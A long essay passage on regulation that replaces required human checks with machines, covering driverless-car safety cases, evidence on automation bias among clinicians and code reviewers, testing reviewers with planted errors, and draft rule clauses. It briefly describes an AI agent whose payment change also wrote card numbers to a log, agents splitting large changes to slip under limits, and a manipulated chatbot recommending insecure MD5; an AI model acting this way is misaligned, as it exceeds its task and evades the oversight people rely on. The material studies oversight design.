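The UN texts replace the driver with several requirements on the manufacturer. The first is to define an operating domain. In the January draft that Sidley describes, the manufacturer has to state the conditions in which the system will work, including road types, speeds, weather, light and surrounding traffic. A human driver's licence has few such limits, because the law leaves drivers to judge when fog is too thick.

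The manufacturer then has to present a safety case, which is an assurance case that the car poses no unreasonable risk within that domain. One claim might be that the car won't hit a pedestrian who steps out between parked vans. The argument might be that it slows down wherever its view is blocked, and the evidence might come from simulations, track tests and road logs. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, stresses that no single validation method is sufficient. Even then, an assessor could ask whether the simulated pedestrians move like real ones.

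The best-known model for such a document is UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020. It lists hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, requires an independent assessment, and calls for indicators that would reveal after launch that an assumption was wrong. It doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a particular road test. It also covers a driver's jobs besides driving, such as making sure that passengers are safe.

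Critics can object that the company decides how its own safety is judged. The objection is reasonable because the UN approach relies more on safety cases, company processes and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Supporters can reply that a company can train its software to pass a fixed set of tests, and no such set could cover every street. Authorities may also audit the company and demand more tests. How well this works will depend on whether they have staff who can find the weak step in a very long safety case.

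The company must also have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks over the vehicle's whole life, with regular audits. The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Regulation 157 had quantified that standard for one situation, when another car cuts in. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so a car at 60 km/h travels 19 metres before braking starts.

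The new texts have no such figures. Under proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would explain how it applies the comparison, and no method would count as better than another. Some people also think the benchmark is too low. The Scottish Law Commission, which worked on the question with its counterpart for England and Wales, recorded the view that this benchmark and two alternatives, including "safer than the average human driver", were all inadequate.

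Finally, manufacturers have to monitor their cars in service and report safety problems. The US already requires crash reports, but their accuracy depends on the company's honesty. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

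People still help operate driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has staff who respond when its cars send requests for help with unclear situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many cars reached unlit traffic lights and sent requests for confirmation at the same time. This created a backlog, and some cars blocked junctions. The service still relied on enough staff being free to answer. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

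### The crash record

Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The human benchmark came from police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

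Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers were. They were also in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

One dispute concerns crashes that human drivers never report. The researchers raised the human injury rate to allow for a federal estimate that police miss 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, an 80% reduction would still be about 71%. As another check, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo staff took part in both studies, although the crash reports are public.

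Choosing which drivers to compare the cars with is harder, because the police data include drunk, tired and speeding drivers. A car could beat their average without matching a competent and careful driver. Waymo addressed this in 2022 by simulating a small set of real fatal crashes with an always-attentive model driver in place of one of the people involved. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%, a much narrower lead than in the comparison with police data.

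The study's 56.7 million miles are too few to compare deaths, since the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. The study covers one company, mostly on city streets, and provides no evidence about Tesla's cars. Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because the school district in Austin had caught its cars on camera driving past stopped school buses.

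### Why driving came first

A car can usually stop, although pulling over is not always safe, as the Cruise crash showed. An airliner can't stop in flight, and a hospital can't simply halt a patient's treatment. Trading firms can stop their programs with kill functions, and this may be one reason regulators let the programs send orders without approval.

Driving also gives fast, countable results. A crash is usually obvious within seconds, and police records and mileage provide a human crash rate to compare with the software's. If software misses a tumour, nobody may know for years. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Retinal screening, where software already makes the decision, is more like driving because specialists can check its answers.

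Companies could also expand gradually, from cars with test drivers to empty cars and from a few streets to whole cities, while owning the fleet and collecting its data. A bank can similarly limit a lending model to small loans, but it would still wait years to see which ones default.

The driver was also there mainly to prevent crashes. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for human involvement. Two of them, error correction and backup, cover most of what a driver does for other road users, and a machine can take over both. Someone also has to be held responsible for a crash, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves much of the driver's liability to a company. Few passengers feel they have a right to a human driver, but patients and loan applicants may want a person who can listen and explain, which a lower error rate would not give them.

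## Does the required person catch the machine's errors?

Crash records show roughly how often human drivers fail, but few companies or regulators have comparable figures for the clinicians, code reviewers and quality officers whom other rules require. Those rules usually rely on these people to catch the machine's errors, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

### The arithmetic of a human check

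Two numbers determine how many of a machine's errors get past a reviewer:

Errors that get through = the machine's error rate × the chance that the reviewer misses an error, given that the machine made it

The second number is the rate at which reviewers miss errors after seeing the machine's wrong answer. A company can easily get it wrong by testing its reviewers on their own. They might miss 10% of errors in that test but 50% after seeing the machine's wrong answer.

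Suppose a machine produces 100,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong.

| Review | Chance of missing an error | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| The reviewer works out an answer before seeing the machine's | 10% | 100 |
| The reviewer sees the machine's answer first | 50% | 500 |
| The reviewer has time to check only one output in five properly | 82% | 820 |

In the last row, a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of errors, but the reviewer has only two minutes per output. They check a fifth of the outputs properly and accept the rest, so they catch 18% of the errors.

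In the earlier drug-dose example, if clinicians caught half of the wrong doses instead of nine in ten, five times as many would reach patients.

Reviewers can also add errors by changing correct answers. If the reviewer in the third row wrongly changes 1% of the 99,000 correct outputs, that creates 990 new errors, almost twice as many as the 500 they catch. This matters more as machines improve, because a smaller share of the outputs need correcting.

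Rare errors are also harder to notice. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day from a machine that errs once in 1,000 will see an error about once every 20 working days. Airport screeners miss a larger share of dangerous items when such items are rare, and people who check software presumably do the same with errors.

FDA's view that urgency increases automation bias has only mixed support. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and another in which they relied on it less. Urgency can still weaken review without increasing bias, because a reviewer can't complete a ten-minute check in two minutes.

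### Clinicians who see a wrong answer

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

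Even the experts were wrong more than half the time in the cases where a reviewer is supposed to help. Correct suggestions may account for some of the gap by helping the radiologists, since the comparison isn't with radiologists working unaided. The pretend product also made far more errors than a hospital would accept.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave multiple-choice questions to 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

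The published counts also give the second number in the formula. The model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the physicians were wrong 44 times (48%) when they answered alone and 61 times (66%) after seeing the model's answer. They changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected none of their own mistakes.

Across all the questions, the unaided physicians were wrong only 29% of the time, so the questions the model got wrong were also unusually hard for people. A company that tests its reviewers on ordinary cases will therefore underestimate how many of the machine's errors they miss, even if the machine's answers don't influence them.

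The sources made the model more persuasive whether or not it was right. When physicians had the right answer and the model was wrong, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the model, and in 2 of 25 if they didn't. The numbers are small, but they are a problem for rules that rely on clinicians reviewing the basis for a recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

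Two other trials found much less deference. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120, and the researchers counted 12 of these in which a pathologist did worse by adopting its error. This count presumably leaves out errors the pathologist would have made anyway. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often the doctors caught a mistake.

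### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

Chanda and colleagues' results can also be read as a test of physicians reviewing a model's answers. The model alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, more than the physicians achieved with its help. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right, mostly because they kept their own mistaken answers. Each question had a single best answer, and such questions suit a model better than a patient with a vague complaint does.

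*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern earlier, in 370 results pooled from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more promise. According to MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work, combinations tend to succeed where people outperform the AI. A required human check may therefore help while the person outperforms the machine but do harm once the machine is better.

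The pooled experiments used older systems, but newer trials with language models have not overturned the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view. However, they weren't clearly better than the AI alone. Meta-analyses from the same year also found that clinicians do better on several measures of diagnosis with a language model than without one, although the results vary widely and many of the studies have a risk of bias.

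People can add more when they make their own judgement instead of adopting the machine's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes.

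### The Swedish breast screening trial

The best evidence in favour of people working with AI comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software decided whether a scan needed one radiologist or two and helped them find suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come with more false alarms.

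The main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which can include cancers that radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% difference could be due to chance, but the researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit they had set in advance.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar results elsewhere. In a German study of about 463,000 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and recalled about as many women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the improvement.

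These results are compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Radiologists may accept some of the software's mistakes and still find more cancers overall, because the software also points out cancers they would have missed. Patients benefit from the overall result, so a regulator choosing between two ways to screen should give the Swedish trial much more weight than an experiment that deliberately introduced errors.

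In the trial's AI group, about 90% of scans had a single reader, and total reading work fell by 44%. A rule requiring two radiologists for every scan would have prevented this reduction. But every scan had at least one radiologist reading it, so the trial doesn't show what would happen with none.

### People who review AI-written code

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code than before approving a human colleague's.

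Records of actual reviews are less reassuring. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The reviewers approved 28% of the agents' changes in their earliest reviews and 42% in their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

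Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved. The agents received updates during the study, and the data include no measure of code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' code.

Some changes get no human review, so no reviewer can catch their errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of the changes from people running fleets of agents.

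Controlled experiments suggest that whether reviewers catch errors depends more on how complex the code is than on who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues summarise *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. Telling them that an AI had written a revision had no clear effect, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who started from an automated review found no more of the planted bugs than those who worked entirely by hand.

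Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI didn't change their ratings, but they rated identical code higher when its author was described as senior. Three of the pieces contained planted bugs, and some engineers left no comments on them. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment. A rule could also require a comment, but neither a comment nor a signature proves that the reviewer looked for bugs.

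Warnings may not help much either. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues had a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommend MD5, an insecure method of protecting data, to 76 developers. Warnings didn't overcome the developers' over-reliance on ChatGPT. Under the EU AI Act, overseers are meant to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may do little unless the way they work also changes.

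### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the available evidence suggests that people mostly can't.

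Green argues that a mandate can therefore legitimise a flawed system without protecting the people the system affects. Suppose a welfare agency wants software that wrongly stops one payment in 20. The agency would struggle to defend it without a human check, but adding one lets the agency say that an official makes the final decision, even if that official approves almost everything. When someone wrongly loses their income, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the official. Green would instead require the agency, before adopting the software, to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

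Workload makes the official's job harder. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

Better design may improve oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an interface change in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained a serious, deliberate error in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence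 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light would be less useful if the other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT. A simpler approach is for people to decide before seeing the machine's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the measures that reduce over-reliance. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study that took this approach. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan the AI gave a high enough risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI improved on conventional double reading, but this design saves the radiologists no reading time.

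Another option is to hide the machine's doubtful answers. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) reports that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led people to miss more true cases.

Defenders of oversight can also point out that people do more than catch errors. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that a clinical expert should keep the authority to decide and accountability for the decision, but warns that the expert may gradually become a weaker check. An official may know that a claimant missed an appointment because of a hospital stay. Uber's drivers needed someone with the authority to hear their side, and a pilot who distrusts a system can switch it off. These people can be worth having even if they miss most of the machine's errors.

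I don't think either reply defeats Green's argument. Under the first, oversight still needs evidence, which is what Green asks for. The second gives good reasons to keep a person, but not to treat a system as safer because that person is there. Even if an agency employs an official to hear complaints, it can still be required to show that its software rarely stops the wrong payment.

### Testing reviewers as airports test screeners

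Airport screeners have to notice something rare, and threat image projection measures how well they do it. The software adds pictures of weapons and other prohibited items to the X-ray images of passengers' bags during normal work, records whether the screener notices each one, and then tells them. Screeners therefore see more threats than they otherwise would and get feedback that real bags almost never provide. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company has supported regulated use of the system for cabin baggage in Britain's aviation security programme for over 20 years.

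A company could test its software reviewers in the same way. At the pump manufacturer, a quality team could occasionally add a faulty change to the review queue, such as a dosing routine that treats pounds as kilograms. The system would record the reviewer's decision, reveal the test and block the change from release, even if the reviewer had approved it. In a hospital, it would be safer to use invented patients than to put a wrong dose in a real patient's record.

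A company needs dozens of tests to show that a reviewer reliably catches errors. If a reviewer catches all of 29 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors of that kind. If they miss one, the company needs 46 tests to support the same claim, which would take almost two years at two tests a month. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data to get a large enough sample, using a large library of threats that represents the items screeners have to find, and considering how difficult each image is.

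A representative library is harder to build for AI. Airports know what a gun looks like, but a company can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's real ones, reviewers will score well and still miss the real ones. The company could reduce this problem by planting mistakes the model has actually made, including those discovered only after release.

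Planted errors also change the reviewer's behaviour, which is partly their purpose. If the model errs once in 1,000 outputs and the company plants 20 errors in every 1,000, the reviewer sees 21 times as many errors as before. This should keep them alert, but the company can't use their test score to predict how they would perform once the tests stop.

### What a rule should ask of a human check

A rule that keeps a human check should first state what the person is there to do. If their job is to hear an appeal or answer for a decision, the rule should give them the information, time and authority to do it. The rule shouldn't also let the organisation rely on them to catch errors unless the organisation has evidence that they do.

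If the person is there to catch errors, the rule should require the organisation to measure how often they miss errors the machine has made, or realistic copies of them. Drapeau's conditions for drug makers, which are realistic time pressure and a new test for each version of the system, would suit other fields too. The organisation should also count how often reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones. It should have initial results before the system goes into use, for the reasons Green gives.

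The rule could let each company choose how to help reviewers catch the machine's errors. One company might have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, while another might give them fewer cases or better tools. A regulator mostly needs to know whether the method works, and inspectors could check this by planting errors of their own and seeing whether reviewers catch them.

The share of errors a reviewer may miss should depend on how much harm an error could do and how often the machine errs. If a hospital can tolerate one wrong dose in 10,000 orders and its software makes one in 1,000, its clinicians may miss no more than 10% of the errors. If tests show that they miss half, adding a signature won't meet the target, and the hospital has to improve the check or find software that errs no more than once in 5,000 orders.

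## How could a human-review clause be rewritten?

A rule that lets a machine replace a reviewer needs at least as much testing as a rule that keeps one, and it also needs new wording. FDA's clause on automated weighing and the UN's rules for driverless cars each found wording for part of the problem. A drafter in another field could work in five steps:

1. Name the function that the person serves.
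2. State that function as an objective, without specifying who or what achieves it.
3. Set the evidence a machine must show before it may take over.
4. Limit the conditions in which it may do so, such as the software version and the type of case.
5. State what brings the person back, such as a missed error or an update.

The first step is the easiest to get wrong, because the same person often serves several functions.

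| What the person is there for | Possible objective | Can a test show that a machine meets it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | No more than a stated share of errors gets through | Yes |
| Independence | The checker is unlikely to repeat the author's mistakes, and the author can't influence it | Largely, by testing it on the author's own mistakes |
| Intervention | The system reaches a safe state within a set time | Yes |
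| Judgement | The decision takes account of everything relevant, including things nobody listed beforehand | Only partly |
| Accountability | A named person or company answers for the result | No, because this depends on the law |
| Hearing an appeal | Someone who can change the decision listens to whoever it affects | No, if people have a right to a human listener |

A drafter who thinks only about errors may accidentally remove the other functions. The three drafts below illustrate the method, and no regulator has proposed them.

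### Independent code review

At software levels A and B, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to verify that source code complies with its low-level requirements. The reviewer is there to find errors and to be independent of the author. A qualified tool can already take the reviewer's place, but DO-178C doesn't settle when one language model is independent of another. A new clause might read:

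> A checker other than the author shall determine whether the source code meets its low-level requirements. The checker may be software if, in a blind test, it missed no more faults than qualified reviewers did in the same code. The test shall include the kinds of faults this author makes. This permission covers only the programming language, the software level, and the versions of any software that wrote or checked the code in the test. If any of these changes, or if someone later finds a fault that the checker missed, a qualified person shall review the code until the checker passes a new test.

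Under the sentence about the author's own faults, a company that uses a second copy of a model to review the first copy's code has to show that the second copy catches the first one's mistakes. Without that sentence, the second copy would count as independent merely because it is a separate copy.

The company could still choose weak reviewers for the comparison. If tired engineers miss 40 of 100 faults, a checker that misses 39 would pass. The clause therefore needs a fixed limit on missed faults as well as a comparison with people.

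A checker that rejects all code would also pass, since it never misses a fault. Engineers would soon get used to overruling it, and whoever overruled it would become the real reviewer. To prevent this, the clause could limit false alarms and treat each overruling as a review that the code's author may not carry out.

### Clinical evaluation of an image

In Great Britain, a hospital has to ensure that a trained person interprets each X-ray or CT scan and records the result. That person finds disease and judges what the image means for the patient. The requirement also ensures that someone uses an image for which the patient has received radiation. A new clause might read:

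> The employer shall ensure that every exposure leads to a recorded interpretation, including its implications for the patient. Software may provide the interpretation if the regulator has authorised it for that type of examination and it detects nothing that a competent operator would report. The authorisation shall limit the share of cleared images that contain a serious finding. Operators shall read a random sample of the cleared images. If the sample indicates that the software has exceeded the limit, or if the software, scanners or patients change materially, operators shall read every image until the regulator renews the authorisation.

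The phrase "nothing that a competent operator would report" prevents the maker from defining a normal image as one that only lacks certain conditions. Without it, software that checks only for pneumonia might label a chest X-ray normal even if it shows a small tumour.

The random sample may fail to show that the software misses too many serious findings. Suppose the limit is one missed finding per 1,000 cleared images, and the software misses two. A hospital that checks 100 images has an 82% chance of finding no missed cases. Even if it checks 1,000, the chance is 14%. The authorisation would have to set the sample size, and hospitals might have to combine their results.

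Returning to human review could be harder than the clause implies, because a hospital whose software has cleared 200 images a day for several years may no longer employ enough radiologists to read them. The clause should therefore require a realistic plan for finding enough radiologists.

The draft also moves some judgement to the doctor who requested the image. A patient who is coughing up blood may still need a CT scan after a normal X-ray, and a radiologist might have suggested one.

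### Management approval of a software change

The payment card standard requires authorised parties to approve each change to a system in use, and auditors of listed companies look for similar approvals. The approver gives the company's consent and answers for the release. The requirement also stops programmers from putting their own code into use. As the double-charging example showed, an approver may not be much good at finding errors. A new clause might keep the manager but change what they approve:

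> An accountable manager shall approve each software change before it goes into use, or approve in advance a class of changes that may go into use without separate approval. The manager shall define each class by the code and data its changes may affect, the tests they must pass, and the total loss they may cause in a month. The release system shall block any change outside an approved class. No person or software that writes changes may alter the classes, the tests or the release system. Approval of a class ends after six months, or at once if its changes exceed the loss limit.

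If the clause let managers define a class of changes by purpose, such as "minor fixes", almost any change could fit. The agent's new payment code fixed how the system retries charges, but it also wrote card numbers to a log. A class limited to the retry code would exclude that change.

An agent could also split a large change into ten small ones, and the monthly total addresses this only if the company can enforce it. An automatic spending limit would work better than a manager's estimate of the worst case. Nobody at Knight Capital, for example, would have estimated that reusing an old order marker could lose $460 million.

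The current card standard already lets companies do part of what this clause would allow. Under its "customized approach", a company can meet the stated objective of most requirements with different controls if an assessor tests them. The company would have to persuade the assessor that approving a class of changes authorises each change within it.

### Approving a medical device's future changes

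Medical device regulators have developed a similar arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its product, and the regulator authorises future updates before they are built. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a procedure for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

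Suppose a company wants to retrain its lung-nodule software every six months on images from newer scanners. The description would specify the kinds of scanner. The change plan might require each version to find at least 92% of the nodules in 1,000 scans that weren't used to train it. The impact assessment might list the risk that the software gets worse on older scanners and link it to a test on those scanners. If a new version finds only 91% of the nodules, the company can't release it under the plan.

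According to IMDRF, the acceptance criteria should be quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. The plan should also specify whether software will install an update automatically or a person will review it first. A regulator can therefore make one decision in advance that covers many later updates.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies the idea to AI devices. A company needs a new submission if a change is outside the plan or can't meet the plan's criteria, as Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. FDA had accepted some plans before Congress expressly authorised them in 2022, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Such plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counted 86 AI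 devices that FDA authorised that quarter, and twelve of their records mentioned a plan.

A plan can't remove the clinician from a product whose intended use includes one, because IMDRF allows only changes that stay within the original intended use. The company can use the plan to make the nodule software better at marking scans for a radiologist, but not to let it clear scans alone.

A legislator could still borrow the structure. A clause on clinical evaluation might authorise reviewers to switch from reading every image to reading a sample once the software had met criteria set at the start. The regulator would have to choose those criteria when it knew least about the software, so it would need a way to revise them. IMDRF expects most revisions to a device's change plan to need new authorisation.

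### The argument that DO-178C leaves out

If a clause sets an objective, the company has to argue that its evidence is good enough, for instance in an assurance case. In 2012 the FAA and NASA's Langley Research Center began a project to write out the argument implicit in DO-178C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) describes the result.

The argument consists of conclusions, premises that support them, and warrants that explain why the premises are sufficient. For level D software, the main conclusion is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Its two premises are that the high-level requirements properly reflect what the aircraft system needs from the software, and that the finished program satisfies those requirements.

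Holloway and Graydon then looked for the support for each premise. At level D, DO-178C requires evidence that the high-level requirements comply with and trace to the system requirements, and that they are accurate and consistent. But neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why this evidence is sufficient. Holloway and Graydon had decided to speculate as little as possible, so their warrant only asserts that it is.

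The committee that wrote DO-178C could not easily have supplied the missing reasons for its objectives. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on why. They agreed even less about why an objective applied at one software level and not another.

Nobody fully recorded what independent review was supposed to add at level B, which is a serious obstacle to replacing a human reviewer. A company can show that its software finds as many faults as a person does, but it is much harder to show that the software provides everything the review was meant to add. A drafter who follows the five steps would at least record the clause's purpose for the next drafter.

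Replacement is also easier because the argument for safety rests on DO-178C's objectives. Holloway and Graydon left out almost all of the standard's suggested activities, because a company may propose different ones. Changing how a company performs a check therefore doesn't necessarily undermine the case for safety.

The researchers also found that correct software can count as safe under DO-178C only because a separate process has assessed the aircraft's hazards and supplied suitable requirements. They questioned whether this separation can last as software takes over more functions.

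Holloway and Graydon concluded that an alternative to DO-178C built entirely on assurance cases "seems feasible". The FAA was already working on a short set of "overarching properties" for such an alternative. Holloway and Graydon's assurance case covered the standard in general, and they suggested writing one for a realistic software product as a later project. They also thought nobody could judge many of the supporting arguments without the details of a particular product.

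### Can a safety case mislead its authors?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that they invite confirmation bias. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

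Critics often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. In a 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called that work the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire, but the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

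Defenders of safety cases can point out that Haddon-Cave didn't recommend abolishing them. The review called for shortening them and renaming them "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. A company could also fill in a checklist carelessly. *Explicate '78* supports another reply, that a checklist standard also depends on an argument. If nobody writes that argument down, the people who made it may be just as biased, and outsiders will find the bias harder to notice.

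Some researchers have changed the method in response to the criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby's "Assurance 2.0" requires the people writing a case to record possible reasons why each claim might be false, called defeaters, and then deal with them. This answers Leveson better than the comparison with checklists does, but the writers may still choose objections they know they can answer. Someone with no stake in approval should therefore raise some of the objections. For the code-review draft, an outside assessor could choose the faults in the blind test.

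A British defence standard defines a safety case as a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" argument. Holloway and Graydon left those adjectives out of their definition because a document can be a safety case without being any of these things.

### Who can change the wording, and how fast

A drafter also has to persuade whoever owns the text. The time this takes varies widely.

| Type of text | Who can change it | Example | Time taken |
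|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | The EU AI Act's new dates | About nine months from proposal to law |
| Regulation | An agency or minister, within powers set by statute | FDA's device quality rule | Two years from proposal to final rule, and two more before it took effect |
| Guidance | The agency alone, usually after public comment | FDA's guidance on change plans for AI devices | About 20 months from draft to final version, with a revision in 2025 |
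| Consensus standard | A committee of companies, regulators and other experts | DO-178C | Seven years |

Statutes usually aren't the fastest rules to change. The US requirement that a physician interpret mammograms has been in statute since 1992. EU lawmakers were mostly postponing duties before a deadline, which is simpler than deciding what must be proven about a machine.

In December 2004, the bodies behind DO-178C approved a committee to revise the previous edition. The committee first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and regulators recognised the new documents in 2013. It produced only an update, because it had been told to stay compatible with the old edition wherever possible. A committee approved in December 2026 and working at the same pace would finish in November 2033.

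International agreement on guidance can also be slow. IMDRF approved a draft of its change-plan document for consultation a year after assigning the work, according to RAPS's *IMDRF plans new PCCP guideline, adds new affiliate*, and published the final version in August 2026. IMDRF (2025) acknowledges that each regulator may then need at least another year to implement such a document.

FDA hasn't yet issued draft guidance for devices that use generative AI, but it published a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that requirements would depend on a device's autonomy and clinical significance. The discussion paper also proposes a "competency assessment", modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*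 (2026) notes that the paper changes no policy and leaves open whether existing law allows these approaches. FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The British government would have to amend a regulation to adopt the draft image clause. The card industry's council could adopt the draft clause on software changes by itself, although auditors of listed companies would still apply their own standards. The draft code-review clause could be added to a new edition of DO-178C, but an aircraft company could also propose it earlier as an alternative method for one product.

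### The exemption FDA refused

US device law has a faster route for removing a regulator's check. Anyone may petition FDA to exempt a type of moderate-risk device from 510(k) review. FDA must publish the petition, allow 60 days for comments and decide within 120 days of publication. If FDA doesn't respond within 180 days of receiving the petition, the petition counts as granted, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

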